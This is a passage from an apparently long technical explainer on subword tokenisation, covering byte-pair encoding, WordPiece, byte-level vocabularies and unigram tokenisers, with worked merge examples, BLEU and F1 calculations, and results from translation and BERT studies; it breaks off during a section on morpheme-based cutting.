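Neural translation systems of the time usually had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. To see what such a list leaves out, Sennrich and colleagues took 100 German word tokens from outside the 50,000 most frequent types in their training text and sorted them:

| Kind | Number | A typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 56 | "solar system", German "Sonnensystem" (Sonne + System) |
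| Names | 21 | "Barack Obama", the same in German |
| Loanwords with a common origin | 6 | "emancipate", German "emanzipieren" |
| Words with a regular affix | 5 | "sweetish", German "süßlich" |
| Numbers and computer-language identifiers | 2 | |

The paper lists no category for the other ten. A good translator could handle most of the words in the sample without having seen them before, by translating or copying their parts. The sample is small, and a language that doesn't write its compounds as single words would give a different mix of categories.

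Word-level systems often replaced UNK in the finished translation by looking up the matching source word in a dictionary, or by copying it if the dictionary had no entry. This assumes that each source word matches one target word, which fails for compounds such as the single German word for "sewage water treatment plant". Splitting words into pieces also suits the attention mechanism, which weights the source units by their relevance at each step of the translation. If a compound enters the system as several pieces, the network can attend to the piece for "sewage" while it writes that word, which it can't do when a single vector represents the whole compound.

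### From compression to a vocabulary

*A New Algorithm for Data Compression* (Gage, 1994) described BPE as a way to shrink files. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes, replaces every occurrence with a byte that does not appear in the data, and repeats this until no pair is frequent enough or no unused bytes remain. It stores the list of replacements with the compressed data. In Gage's example, ABABCABCD becomes XXCXCD when X replaces AB, and then XYYD when Y replaces XC. Replacements can contain earlier replacements, so ten of them can reduce 1,024 identical bytes to one.

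Sennrich and colleagues used byte-pair encoding mainly to get a list of frequent strings, rather than to shorten the text. Their version starts with a vocabulary of single characters and an end-of-word mark, written · here. Each merge joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol and adds it to the vocabulary. (WordPiece chooses its merges by a different rule.) Pairs never cross word boundaries, so the program can work from a list of distinct words and their counts. The number of merges is the only setting to choose.

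### Four merges by hand

One of the paper's toy examples uses the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Suppose that they occur 5, 2, 6 and 3 times. At the start, every word is a string of single characters:

- l o w · (5 times)
- l o w e s t · (2 times)
- n e w e r · (6 times)
- w i d e r · (3 times)

The pairs e+r and r+· both occur in "newer" and "wider", so each has a count of 6 + 3 = 9. In this example, ties go to the pair that comes first in the word.

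| Merge | Pair counts before the merge | New symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e+r 9, r+· 9, w+e 8, l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+· 5, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+e 3, e+s 2, s+t 2, t+· 2 | er |
| 2 | er+· 9, l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+er 6, w+· 5, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+er 3, w+e 2, e+s 2, s+t 2, t+· 2 | er· |
| 3 | l+o 7, o+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+er· 6, w+· 5, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+er· 3, w+e 2, e+s 2, s+t 2, t+· 2 | lo |
| 4 | lo+w 7, n+e 6, e+w 6, w+er· 6, w+· 5, w+i 3, i+d 3, d+er· 3, w+e 2, e+s 2, s+t 2, t+· 2 | low |

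Each merge changes the counts of neighbouring pairs. The count of w+e is 8 at first, from "lowest" and "newer". It drops to 2 after the first merge, because the "w" in "newer" is now followed by "er".

After four merges, the vocabulary has 15 symbols: ten letters, the end mark and the four new ones. The corpus has shrunk from 88 symbols to 56.

The word "lower" does not occur in this corpus. To cut it, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them:

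l o w e r · → l o w er · → l o w er· → lo w er· → low er·

The result is "low" and "er·", two pieces that appear in the model's training data as parts of other words. Four more merges would add "ne", "new", "newer·" and "low·". The two most frequent words would then be single symbols, while "lower" would still be split into two pieces.

The example also shows two limits. The tokeniser would have to replace the "f" in "flower" with UNK, because that letter is not in the corpus. Because BPE uses the counts of strings and not their meaning, it would also split the rest of the word into "low" and "er·", although a flower has nothing to do with being low.

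### Why pieces solve the output problem

A softmax over pieces never has to score a whole word at once. As with Jozefowicz and colleagues' charLSTM, the probability of "lower" is a product, but with one factor per piece instead of one per letter (h stands for what the network has read and written so far):

p(low er· | h) = p(low | h) × p(er· | low, h)

Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.3 multiply to give 0.006. The end mark in "er·" shows that the word is complete. Since the vocabulary includes single characters, the model can write any word spelled in its alphabet.

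The charLSTM had to spell out even the most frequent words, while BPE writes those in one step. The German training text shows how much this saves. The last column counts unknown tokens in a separate text:

| Units | Tokens | Types | Unknown tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 1,750,000 | 1,079 |
| Morfessor segments | 109 million | 544,000 | 237 |
| Characters | 550 million | 3,000 | 0 |
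| BPE, 59,500 merges | 112 million | 63,000 | 0 |

BPE makes the text 12% longer, while splitting it into characters makes it five and a half times as long. Morfessor keeps the text short, but its vocabulary is still far too large for a softmax, and it leaves some words without a representation.

### BLEU and unigram F1

The usual score for machine translation is BLEU, which compares a translation with one by a human. It takes the share of the system's single words that also occur in the human version (p₁), and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words (p₂ to p₄):

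BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty below 1 for translations shorter than the human one. With shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and no penalty, BLEU is 0.245, usually written as 24.5.

BLEU gives a rare name no more weight than the word "the". Sennrich and colleagues therefore also measured unigram F1, which looks at single words and can be restricted to rare ones. Precision P is the share of the system's words that occur in the human translation, and recall R is the share of the human translator's words that the system produced. In both, a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the other text. F1 combines the two:

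F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the human translation contains ten unseen words and the system produces five unseen words, three of them correct, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4.

### Rare and unseen words in German and Russian

They trained translators from English on 4.2 million German and 2.6 million Russian sentence pairs. "Rare" here means outside the 50,000 most frequent types, which in the German training text is below about 60 occurrences. Each neural system is an average of eight trained models:

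| System | German BLEU | German rare F1 | German unseen F1 | Russian BLEU | Russian rare F1 | Russian unseen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, UNK left in place | 22.8 | 20.4 | 0.0 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Words, UNK replaced by dictionary or copy | 24.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 22.8 | 26.5 | 6.6 |
| 50,000 whole words, pairs of letters for the rest | 25.3 | 40.5 | 30.9 | 24.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 |
| BPE, separate for each language | 24.5 | 40.9 | 29.3 | 23.6 | 29.7 | 15.6 |
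| BPE, joint for both languages | 24.7 | 41.8 | 33.6 | 24.1 | 29.7 | 18.3 |
| Earlier non-neural system | 24.4 | 46.0 | 37.7 | 24.3 | 31.3 | 16.5 |

Compared with the dictionary, joint BPE raised F1 for rare words from 36.8 to 41.8 in German and from 26.5 to 29.7 in Russian. BLEU rose by 1.3 points in Russian but only 0.5 in German, and single models' BLEU scores on the development text varied by up to a point between training runs. The earlier non-neural systems still did better than BPE on rare words in both languages, and the simple letter-pair model had the highest German BLEU.

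For unseen words, the two languages give opposite results. Many unseen German words are names, and English and German share an alphabet, so copying the English spelling is often correct. The dictionary system produced few unseen words, all copied from the English, with 60.6% precision and 26.5% recall. Joint BPE produced more correct words, including new compounds, which raised recall to 29.8%. But it also produced many more wrong ones, which lowered precision to 38.6% and left it with a lower F1.

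In Russian, "Mirzayeva" has to become "Мирзаева", so copying the name in Latin letters is nearly always wrong. On unseen Russian words, the dictionary system had a precision of 9.2% and a recall of 5.2%. Joint BPE reached 21.9% and 15.6% because it had learned to transliterate piece by piece. Its F1 was almost three times as high, but it still produced fewer than one in six of these words correctly.

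### Whole words with too few examples

A longer word list can make translations of rare words worse. Sennrich and colleagues showed this by comparing two German systems that both used pairs of letters for unlisted words. One kept the 50,000 most frequent words whole, and the other kept 500,000, including words that had occurred only twice in training.

The two systems did about equally well on the 50,000 most frequent words. Below that rank, the F1 of the system with the longer list fell steeply as words became rarer. It recovered beyond rank 500,000, where this system also began to split words into pieces. The system with the shorter list was more stable throughout. A word that occurred twice gives the network only two examples to learn its vector from, but its pieces also occur in many other words. Labeau and Allauzen's Czech model improved for a similar reason when they removed the learned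 output vectors of rare words.

This comparison used letter pairs, but the same reasoning applies to the number of merges in BPE. More merges keep more words whole but leave fewer examples of each unit.

### "Asinin-Situation" and other errors

Joint BPE correctly translated "health research institutes" as the compound "Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute", written in four pieces, while the dictionary system left out the word for "health". But joint BPE translated "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation" instead of "dumme Situation". Many English words have a German counterpart with nearly the same spelling, such as "claustrophobia" and "Klaustrophobie", and the model treated "asinine" as one of them. The result looks like a German word, but a German reader would not understand it. The pieces "as", "in" and "ine" let the model represent and write the word without any evidence of its meaning.

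Other errors come from splitting the same word differently in two languages. When Sennrich and colleagues learned separate merges for English and Russian, the English training text contained "p|rak|ri|ti" and the Russian text contained the equivalent of "pra|krit|i". The network learned from such pairs to translate "rak" as "pra", so it turned "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, into "prafisk". Joint BPE learns its merges from both languages, with the Russian words temporarily in Latin letters, so that words are split more similarly in the two languages. With joint BPE, the network transliterated "rakfisk" correctly.

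BPE can also split forms of the same word differently within a single language. *Continuous Learning in Neural Machine Translation using Bilingual Dictionaries* (Niehues, 2021) gives the German word for "concentric" as an example. BPE split the dictionary form "konzentrisch" into "konzent|ris|ch" and the inflected form "konzentrischer" into "kon|zentr|ischer", so the two forms share no pieces. A model that receives the dictionary form can't copy any of its pieces when it has to write the inflected form.

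Niehues measured the effect on talks translated from English to German, using words that were rare in or absent from the training text. In some tests, the input included the dictionary form of the German translation. These are the shares of words that the model translated in the correct form:

| Test words | BPE | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| All, no dictionary entry | 34% | 48% |
| All, with dictionary entry | 48% | 76% |
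| Absent from training, no dictionary entry | 22% | 40% |
| Absent from training, with dictionary entry | 34% | 74% |

A dictionary entry helped the character model far more than the BPE model, because the character model could copy the letters and change only the ending. Without dictionary entries, the two models had almost the same BLEU on ordinary test texts (26.2 and 26.6), so BLEU alone would not have shown the difference. The character model took 14 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for the BPE model. A mixed model, which spelled out only words that occurred fewer than 50 times, took 4 hours and reached 75% with dictionary entries.

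### A translator that spells only when it has to

Luong and Manning (2016), in *Achieving Open Vocabulary Neural Machine Translation with Hybrid Word-Character Models*, had already combined words and characters in a different way. Their system translates frequent words whole and uses a charLSTM to compute a vector for each rare source word from its characters. Whenever the system predicts UNK, a second charLSTM generates the word letter by letter. Mielke and Eisner later used a similar division between words and characters in their two-level language model.

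The second charLSTM needs input that identifies the word to spell. Luong and Manning first gave it the vector from which the translator had predicted UNK. But all such vectors must lead to the same prediction, so they may be too similar to distinguish one missing word from another. Computing a separate vector from the same information, with its own learned weights, raised BLEU from 14.1 to 15.6 in a small version of the system.

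They tested it on English to Czech with 15.8 million sentence pairs:

| System | Vocabulary | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Words, UNK replaced by dictionary or copy | 50,000 words | 17.5 |
| Characters only | 200 characters | 17.5 |
| Hybrid | 10,000 words | 17.7 |
| Hybrid | 50,000 words | 19.6 |
| Four hybrid models combined | 50,000 words | 20.7 |

The word-level system took about three weeks to train and the character system about three months. The hybrid was only 10% to 20% slower than a word-level system with the same vocabulary.

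The hybrid also represented rare English words well. On RareWord, the similarity test that Pinter and colleagues used for MIMICK, its vectors scored 47.1, compared with 20.4 for the word-level translator. In its Czech output, it correctly translated "11-year-old" as "jedenáctiletá", where the word-level system had just copied the English. But like Mielke and Eisner's spelling network, it could produce the wrong word of the right kind, as when it translated the name "Shani Bart" as "Graham Bart".

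Luong and Manning objected that BPE translates pieces as if they were words and does not learn how words are related. They did not test BPE on the same data, so their results don't show which method is better. BPE has a practical advantage because it changes only the text that goes into and comes out of the translator, while their hybrid needs two more networks. To save time, they also did not feed each spelled-out word back into the translator, which continues from a plain UNK instead.

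### Bytes instead of characters

BPE over characters still cannot encode a character missing from its training text, such as the "f" in "flower". A real training text includes every English letter but not every character in the world's writing systems. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) note in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper on OpenAI's GPT-2, that covering all of Unicode, the standard list of characters, would take more than 130,000 symbols before the first merge.

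BPE can also start from bytes instead of characters. Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter, three for most Chinese characters and four for most emoji. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the vocabulary can include all of them. BPE can then represent any text without an unknown token.

BPE applied directly to bytes wasted vocabulary space on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". Radford and colleagues therefore prevented merges between different kinds of characters, such as letters and punctuation, with an exception for spaces. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The model can assign a probability to any string. On older benchmarks, however, it had to predict the literal string UNK, which occurred only 26 times in its 40 billion bytes of training text.

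*UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen, Llama 3 and OpenAI's models since GPT-2 as having byte-level vocabularies. Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use a variant called byte fallback, in which ordinary pieces consist of whole characters and single bytes cover everything else.

Byte-level pieces can also make a vocabulary smaller. In *Neural Machine Translation with Byte-Level Subwords*, Wang, Cho and Gu (2019) translated English to German with about 4,000 byte-level pieces and scored 27.1 BLEU, compared with 27.4 for 32,000 ordinary BPE pieces. The sequences are longer, however, and up to half of the pieces in their Japanese–English vocabularies contained parts of characters.

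A test of byte-level BPE on Sinhala showed that a model can represent a text without being able to translate it. The model had been trained to translate 58 other languages into English, and its vocabulary could represent every Sinhala letter even though its training data had not included the script. Without further training, it scored only 0.3 BLEU on Sinhala. After further training on Sinhala, with no change to its vocabulary, it reached 9.0, compared with 7.1 for a model trained on Sinhala alone.

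Rare characters are also hard to produce. The symbol ∀ consists of three bytes, and a byte-level vocabulary may split them between two pieces, neither of which is a character by itself. If a model writes the first piece and then the wrong second piece, the result is not valid text. Firestone and colleagues proved that any vocabulary containing such incomplete pieces can generate invalid sequences.

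In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model learns to avoid this. They trained a model with 355 million parameters on Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, using a small BPE vocabulary with byte fallback. Its perplexity settled after 2.1 billion training tokens, but its ability to complete valid characters without context took 4.2 billion to settle. At the end of training, given a sentence and the first bytes of a missing character, the model still produced the right character only 60.3% of the time. Most of its errors were valid but incorrect characters.

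The model's training text contained only one four-byte character, an emoji of two hearts. When Moon and colleagues gave the model the first byte of 43 other four-byte characters, it produced the two hearts every time. They also tested ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, which completed between 0% and 33% of the characters correctly. Several of these models have large vocabularies that cover most common characters directly, so they were rarely trained to write characters byte by byte, and the test probably understates how well they perform in normal use.

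## WordPiece: from voice search to BERT

Engineers at Google were building vocabularies by merging characters into longer units three years before Sennrich and colleagues adapted BPE to translation. Their method, WordPiece, differs from BPE in how it chooses merges and, in BERT's version, in how it splits words once the vocabulary is built. Google used it for speech recognition, then translation, then BERT, and changed it each time.

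### Searching in a language without spaces

Google launched Japanese voice search in December 2009. As Schuster and Nakajima explained in *Teaching a Computer to Understand Japanese* (2009), Japanese text mostly has no spaces between words, so it is often unclear where a word ends, and a list of all possible words becomes extremely long. But people do type some spaces in search queries. Someone looking for ramen near Tokyo station will often enter "東京駅 ラーメン", with a space between "Tokyo station" and "ramen", and Google wanted to display spoken queries the same way.

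Schuster and Nakajima (2012), in *Japanese and Korean voice search*, described a system that could cope with what they called an infinite vocabulary. Its units came from the text itself, not from a dictionary. A later summary of their paper, *Japanese and Korean Voice Search* (2019), lists the steps:

1. Start with single characters, about 22,000 for Japanese and 11,000 for Korean.
2. Build a language model over the current units.
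3. Consider every unit that could result from joining two existing ones, and add the one that most increases the likelihood of the training text, which is the probability that the model assigns to it.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is long enough or the increase falls below a threshold.

Another set of notes on *Japanese and Korean voice search* gives 200,000 units as a common length for the list. Building a new language model for every candidate pair would take far too long, so the program tested only pairs that occurred in the text and had a real chance of being chosen. It also made several merges at once if they did not affect each other. With these shortcuts, building a list of 200,000 units took a few hours on one machine.

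To keep track of spaces, the system attached a mark (an underscore or tilde, written · here) to each side of a unit that had a space next to it. For example, if it cuts the ramen query into "東京", "駅·" and "·ラーメン", a program can display the result by joining the units, turning each double mark into a space and deleting any remaining single marks. This restores "東京駅 ラーメン". The marks make the list of units longer because each unit can occur in four forms, with a mark on the left, on the right, on both sides or on neither.

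### What a merge gains

The increase in likelihood depends on the language model. The simplest choice is a unigram model, which gives each unit a fixed probability whatever its neighbours are, and the course page *wordpiece tokenization* explains the rule in this way. If unit x occurs n(x) times in a text of N units, its probability is n(x)/N, and the logarithm of the text's likelihood is

L = Σ_x n(x) log(n(x)/N) = Σ_x n(x) log n(x) − N log N

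Now suppose that a is followed by a different unit b in c places, and that we merge them there. The new unit ab occurs c times, a and b each lose c occurrences, and the text becomes c units shorter. The change in L is

gain = c log c + [(n(a) − c) log(n(a) − c) − n(a) log n(a)] + [(n(b) − c) log(n(b) − c) − n(b) log n(b)] − [(N − c) log(N − c) − N log N]

The slope of n log n is log n + 1. If c is small beside n(a) and n(b), each square bracket is therefore about −c times the slope at that point:

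gain ≈ c log c − c(log n(a) + 1) − c(log n(b) + 1) + c(log N + 1)

= c [log(cN / (n(a) n(b))) − 1]

If the units were in random order, a and b would be neighbours about n(a)n(b)/N times. The fraction inside the logarithm is therefore the pair's actual count divided by the count expected by chance. In a text of a million units, with 10,000 occurrences of a and 5,000 of b, the expected count is about 50. If the pair occurs 500 times, the gain is about 500 × (log 10 − 1), or 651. Under this approximation, a pair that occurs less than about 2.7 times as often as expected has a negative gain, however frequent it is.

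### Three rules, three different merges

Many tutorials describe a simpler rule. Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*, a course page from a company whose software for language models is widely used, gives each pair the score

score = c / (n(a) n(b))

Since N is the same for all pairs, this ranks them by the same comparison with chance, but without the factor c in front of the bracket. BPE, by contrast, ranks pairs by c and ignores how often a and b occur elsewhere.

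A small corpus is enough to make the three rules disagree. Suppose that it contains "he" 10 times, "me" 9 times, "hi" 9 times, "up" 8 times and "ox" twice, which makes 76 letters. There are no boundary marks. The counts are too small for the approximation, so the last column uses the exact gain with natural logarithms:

| Pair | Count (BPE) | Simpler score | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
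| h+e | 10 | 0.028 | 3.3 |
| m+e | 9 | 0.053 | 14.5 |
| h+i | 9 | 0.053 | 14.5 |
| u+p | 8 | 0.125 | 25.6 |
| o+x | 2 | 0.5 | 9.2 |

BPE merges h+e, the most frequent pair. The simpler score is highest for o+x, which occurs only twice, because "o" and "x" never occur apart. The likelihood rule selects u+p, which occurs eight times and whose letters also never occur apart.

The simpler score's preference for rare pairs can waste space in a vocabulary. In Hugging Face's demonstration on four sentences, the 70-entry vocabulary included "chapt", from "chapter", which occurred once. "This" occurred three times but was still split into three pieces. Applied exactly as written, the score would give its highest possible value, 1, to two adjacent characters that each occur only once in the whole text. A foreign name or a typing error could easily contain such a pair.

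### Google's translation system

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) used WordPiece to translate with large LSTM networks. It kept a mark only at the beginning of each word, so "Jet makers feud" becomes "·J et ·makers ·fe ud". This is enough to restore the spaces, and each string has at most two forms, with or without the mark, instead of four.

They also made the vocabulary much smaller, and 8,000 to 32,000 pieces gave good translations and fast output in every language pair they tried. For Western languages they kept only about 500 basic characters and replaced the rest with an unknown symbol, to stop very rare characters taking up space. Both languages shared one vocabulary, as in Sennrich and colleagues' joint BPE, and this made names and numbers easier to copy.

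Wu and colleagues first say that training maximises the likelihood of the training text, and then that it selects a vocabulary of a given size that splits the text into as few pieces as possible. These aims can conflict. Merging a pair that occurs c times shortens the text by c units, so the best single step towards the fewest pieces is to merge the most frequent pair, as BPE does. In the toy corpus, merging h+e leaves 66 units and merging u+p leaves 68, although u+p raises the likelihood far more. Wu and colleagues call their algorithm "similar" to BPE and refer to the voice search paper for details.

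Wu and colleagues compared WordPiece with three alternatives on 36 million English–French and 5 million English–German sentence pairs. Their word model knew 212,000 source words and 80,000 target words, and replaced unknown words in its output by copying from the source. The mixed model had 32,000 entries and spelled out all other words in characters, each with a label for the beginning, middle or end of the word. Times are seconds per sentence on ordinary processors:

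| Units | French BLEU | French time | German BLEU | German time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 37.90 | 0.22 | 23.12 | 0.30 |
| Characters | 38.01 | 1.05 | 22.62 | 0.80 |
| Mixed words and characters | 38.39 | 0.28 | 24.17 | 0.33 |
| WordPiece, 8,000 | 38.27 | 0.19 | 23.50 | 0.21 |
| WordPiece, 16,000 | 37.60 | 0.19 | 24.36 | 0.19 |
| WordPiece, 32,000 | 38.95 | 0.21 | 24.61 | 0.19 |

The largest WordPiece model had the best BLEU in both languages, 1.05 points above the word model in French and 1.49 in German. The paper's text gives the German gain as more than 2 points, but its own figures don't support this. The gains in quality are less consistent than the gains in speed. In French, the models with 8,000 and 32,000 pieces did better than the word model, but the one with 16,000 did worse, for no obvious reason.

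In French, the character model came within a point of the best BLEU score but took five times as long per sentence as WordPiece. In German it scored lowest, but its network was also smaller, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The mixed model came close to WordPiece in German but was about 70% slower. Unlike the unigram F1 scores for BPE, these figures don't measure rare or unseen words separately, so they are better evidence that WordPiece is a practical compromise than that it handles new words well.

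### BERT's vocabulary and the missing code

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a WordPiece vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Unlike the translator, it leaves the first piece of a word unmarked and puts "##" before each later piece, so "lossless" becomes "loss ##less".

BERT's tokeniser splits text at spaces and around punctuation before applying WordPiece. One version also converts the text to lower case and removes accents. The guide to BERT's public code, *Smaller BERT Models* (2020), gives the example "John Johanson's", which becomes "john johan ##son ' s". For Chinese, BERT's developers used single characters instead of WordPiece.

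According to the same guide, the public code can't learn a new vocabulary because Google's program for this was written in C++ and depended on internal libraries. Hugging Face therefore calls its own account of the merge rule a "best guess". When its standard software trains a new "WordPiece" vocabulary, it uses BPE.

Google has released another program, which uses neither merges nor likelihood. According to TensorFlow's *Subword tokenizers*, a guide to Google's machine learning software, it follows BERT's own implementation. It starts from whole words and works down:

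1. Count every substring of every word, and set a threshold.
2. Go through the substrings from longest to shortest, and keep each one whose count is above the threshold.
3. Whenever a substring is kept, subtract its count from all shorter strings that begin it.

If "human" appears 113 times, the misspelling "humas" appears 3 times and the threshold is 100, the program keeps "human". It then lowers the count of "huma" from 116 to 3 and drops it, since a tokeniser that has "human" will never use "huma" for that word. But "##uman" still has a count of 113, so the program keeps it, although it is useless here. Further rounds remove such pieces by counting only substrings that start where the previous vocabulary would cut a word. The program tries different thresholds to reach a chosen vocabulary size.

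If TensorFlow's description is right, the likelihood rule that usually defines WordPiece was not used directly to choose BERT's pieces. The top-down program also needs words to start from, and the guide says it doesn't work for Japanese or Korean, the languages for which Google developed WordPiece.

### Cutting a word by longest match

Once the vocabulary is fixed, BERT's tokeniser works the same way however the vocabulary was built. It finds the longest entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts there and repeats this with the remainder. TensorFlow's guide uses "undeniable" as an example. The tokeniser tries "undeniable", "undeniabl" and so on until it finds "un". It then tries "##deniable" and shorter strings until it finds "##deni", and finally it finds "##able".

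The result "un ##deni ##able" keeps both affixes intact, and "loss ##less", an example from *Pretraining without Wordpieces* (2022), is split between its two morphemes. But longest match does not take morphemes into account. The documentation of TFLiteElixir, a programming library, shows "unaffable" as "una ##ffa ##ble". The tokeniser takes "una" because it is longer than "un", and does not revise this choice even though it breaks up both "affable" and the ending "-able".

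Smaller vocabularies produce more splits like this. TensorFlow's tokeniser, with a vocabulary of about 7,000 pieces learned from English talks, splits "searchability" into "search ##ability", but it splits "serendipity" into "s ##ere ##nd ##ip ##ity" and "TensorFlow" into "tens ##or ##f ##low".

A word can also become UNK if the tokeniser reaches a character that has no vocabulary entry. It then discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the whole word. In TFLiteElixir's documentation, "unaffableX" becomes UNK, presumably because the vocabulary has no capital "X". An emoji typed directly after "aridification" would also turn the whole word into UNK if the vocabulary lacked that emoji, since the punctuation step does not separate emoji from words. A character also needs separate entries for the beginning and the inside of a word. In Hugging Face's four-sentence demonstration, "HOgging"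 becomes UNK because "O" is missing as an inner letter. A BPE tokeniser would lose only the unknown character and keep the rest.

Programs have used longest match to find words in Chinese text since the 1980s, as Song and Zhou (2021) note in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*. The usual implementation can take time proportional to the square of a word's length, because it checks the same letters repeatedly. Song and Zhou's version produces the same pieces in time proportional to the word's length, and on ordinary text it ran 8.2 times as fast as Hugging Face's implementation.

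### Replaying merges or comparing probabilities

Even with the same pieces, BPE can split a word differently from longest match, because it applies its merges in the order it learned them. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the merges are g+s, h+u and hu+g, in that order. For "hugs", BPE first joins "g" and "s", then "h" and "u", and ends with "hu ##gs". The third merge can't apply because the "g" is already joined to the "s". Longest match doesn't use the merge order, so it finds "hug" and produces "hug ##s", which happens to be the better analysis.

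Kudo's unigram tokeniser of 2018 compares whole cuts instead. It gives every piece a probability, multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each possible cut, and chooses the cut with the highest product. Suppose that the vocabulary contains all the pieces needed for two cuts of "unaffable", with these invented probabilities:

| Cut | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|
| un, aff, able | 0.01 × 0.0002 × 0.005 | 10⁻⁸ |
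| una, ffa, ble | 0.0001 × 0.00001 × 0.001 | 10⁻¹² |

The first cut is 10,000 times as probable as the second, so the unigram tokeniser chooses it, while longest match would still choose the second. The unigram tokeniser favours frequent pieces, and affixes are often frequent, but its probabilities contain no information about meaning either.

Kudo's method also builds its vocabulary in the opposite direction from the original WordPiece. It starts with a much longer list of frequent strings than it needs and calculates how much the likelihood of the text would fall without each one. It keeps the 80% whose removal would lower the likelihood most, estimates the probabilities again and repeats this until the list is short enough. Because each way of splitting a word has a probability, a developer can also sample different splits of the same word during training. Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*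 lists T5, ALBERT and XLNet among the models that use the method. They combine it with SentencePiece, a program that treats the space as another character, so the text doesn't have to be divided into words first.

### How the pieces become a word

A charCNN combines the letters of a word into one vector before passing it to the language model. BERT instead looks up a vector for each piece and adds two more to it, one for the piece's position in the text and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two input passages. "Loss" and "##less" therefore enter the transformer as two separate items, like two neighbouring words.

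Attention does the combining. From the vector of each piece i, a layer computes three new vectors with learned weights, a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The output for piece i is a weighted sum of all the values:

z_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, where α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. For example, if "##less" in the three pieces "loss ##less audio" has scores of 2 for "loss", 1 for itself and 0 for "audio", the softmax turns them into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output for "##less" is (0.76, 0.33), most of which comes from "loss". The layer adds this to the old vector and processes the sum further. BERT's smaller version repeats the procedure in 12 layers with 12 sets of attention weights each, and the larger one has 24 layers with 16 sets each.

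The network has to learn from its training text that "##less" usually modifies the piece before it. It can then apply this to a new word ending in "-less", provided that the tokeniser splits the word just before the suffix. The vocabulary gives little help, because "less" and "##less" are separate entries with unrelated starting vectors. A frequent word such as "unwanted" may also have its own entry, in which case BERT receives no piece for "un-".

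A charCNN always gives a word the same vector, whereas attention can use the rest of the sentence when it combines a word's pieces. In BERT, each piece's vector can also depend on later pieces, so the vector for "loss" can include information from "##less". In a left-to-right model such as GPT, only the vector for the last piece, "##less", can reflect the whole word.

The word "lossless" still has two vectors after the last layer, so a task that needs one label per word requires a convention. BERT's guide uses the vector for the first piece. In "johan ##son", the vector for "johan" must therefore contain all the information needed to label the name.

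BERT's training on hidden pieces can also weaken the combination. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the pieces at random for the network to predict. In the guide's example, the name "Philammon" is split into "phil ##am ##mon" and only "##am" is hidden, so the network can guess it from the other two pieces without using the rest of the sentence. The developers later decided that this made the task too easy for split words and hid all the pieces of a word together. For the large lower-case model, the score on a question-answering test rose from 91.0 to 92.8, and accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.1% to 87.1%. The model and its vocabulary stayed the same, so the network could learn more than the original training had taught it. These overall scores don't show how much of the improvement came from rare words.

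Like BPE, WordPiece lets a translation model generate a new word piece by piece. BERT can't easily do this because it predicts all masked pieces independently, so neighbouring predictions may not fit together, and the user has to choose the number of pieces in advance.

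## Superbizarre and Turkish: does it matter where a word is cut?

BERT's tokeniser always takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches, so it begins "superbizarre" with the piece "superb". A reader who knows "super-" and "bizarre" can tell that the word is negative, but the network receives a word of praise followed by fragments of "bizarre". Cutting at morpheme boundaries works better for some words, but the evidence that it improves language models in general is much weaker.

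### Stored and computed meanings

In *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) argued that a bad cut should harm only some words. They borrowed a distinction from psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. A person may have the meaning of a complex word stored in memory, or may have to compute it from the stem and its affixes (prefixes and suffixes). In one family of theories, people compute a meaning only if they find none stored. Hofmann and colleagues describe BERT in the same way, except that it has two places to store a meaning:

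| Word | BERT's pieces | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| stabilize | stabilize | Stored in the word's own vector |
| mobilize | mob ##ili ##ze | Can be stored in the network's weights |
| tribalize | tribal ##ize | Computed from the pieces |
| templatize | te ##mp ##lat ##ize | Computed from the pieces |

"Mobilize" occurs 6,904 times in English Wikipedia, the main text on which Google trained BERT. BERT can therefore learn what the word's three pieces mean together, although the cuts ignore its morphemes. "Tribalize" and "templatize" do not occur there, so BERT has to work out their meanings from their pieces. This should be easier with "tribal" and "##ize" than with "te", "##mp" and "##lat". A piece can contain more than one morpheme, as "tribal" does, as long as the cuts fall on morpheme boundaries.

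### One vocabulary, two ways to cut

To test this, Hofmann and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT, meaning they trained the finished network further on a new task, classifying single English words without context. The network had to classify words from Amazon reviews as positive or negative, words from scientific articles as physics or computer science, and words from the discussion site Reddit as entertainment or serious discussion.

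The researchers derived each word's label from the texts containing it. For reviews, for example, they calculated what share of those containing the word had four or five stars. They ranked the words by this share and used the top and bottom thirds as the two classes. The three collections have between 85,362 and 239,727 words each, and a fifth of each collection served as test words that did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

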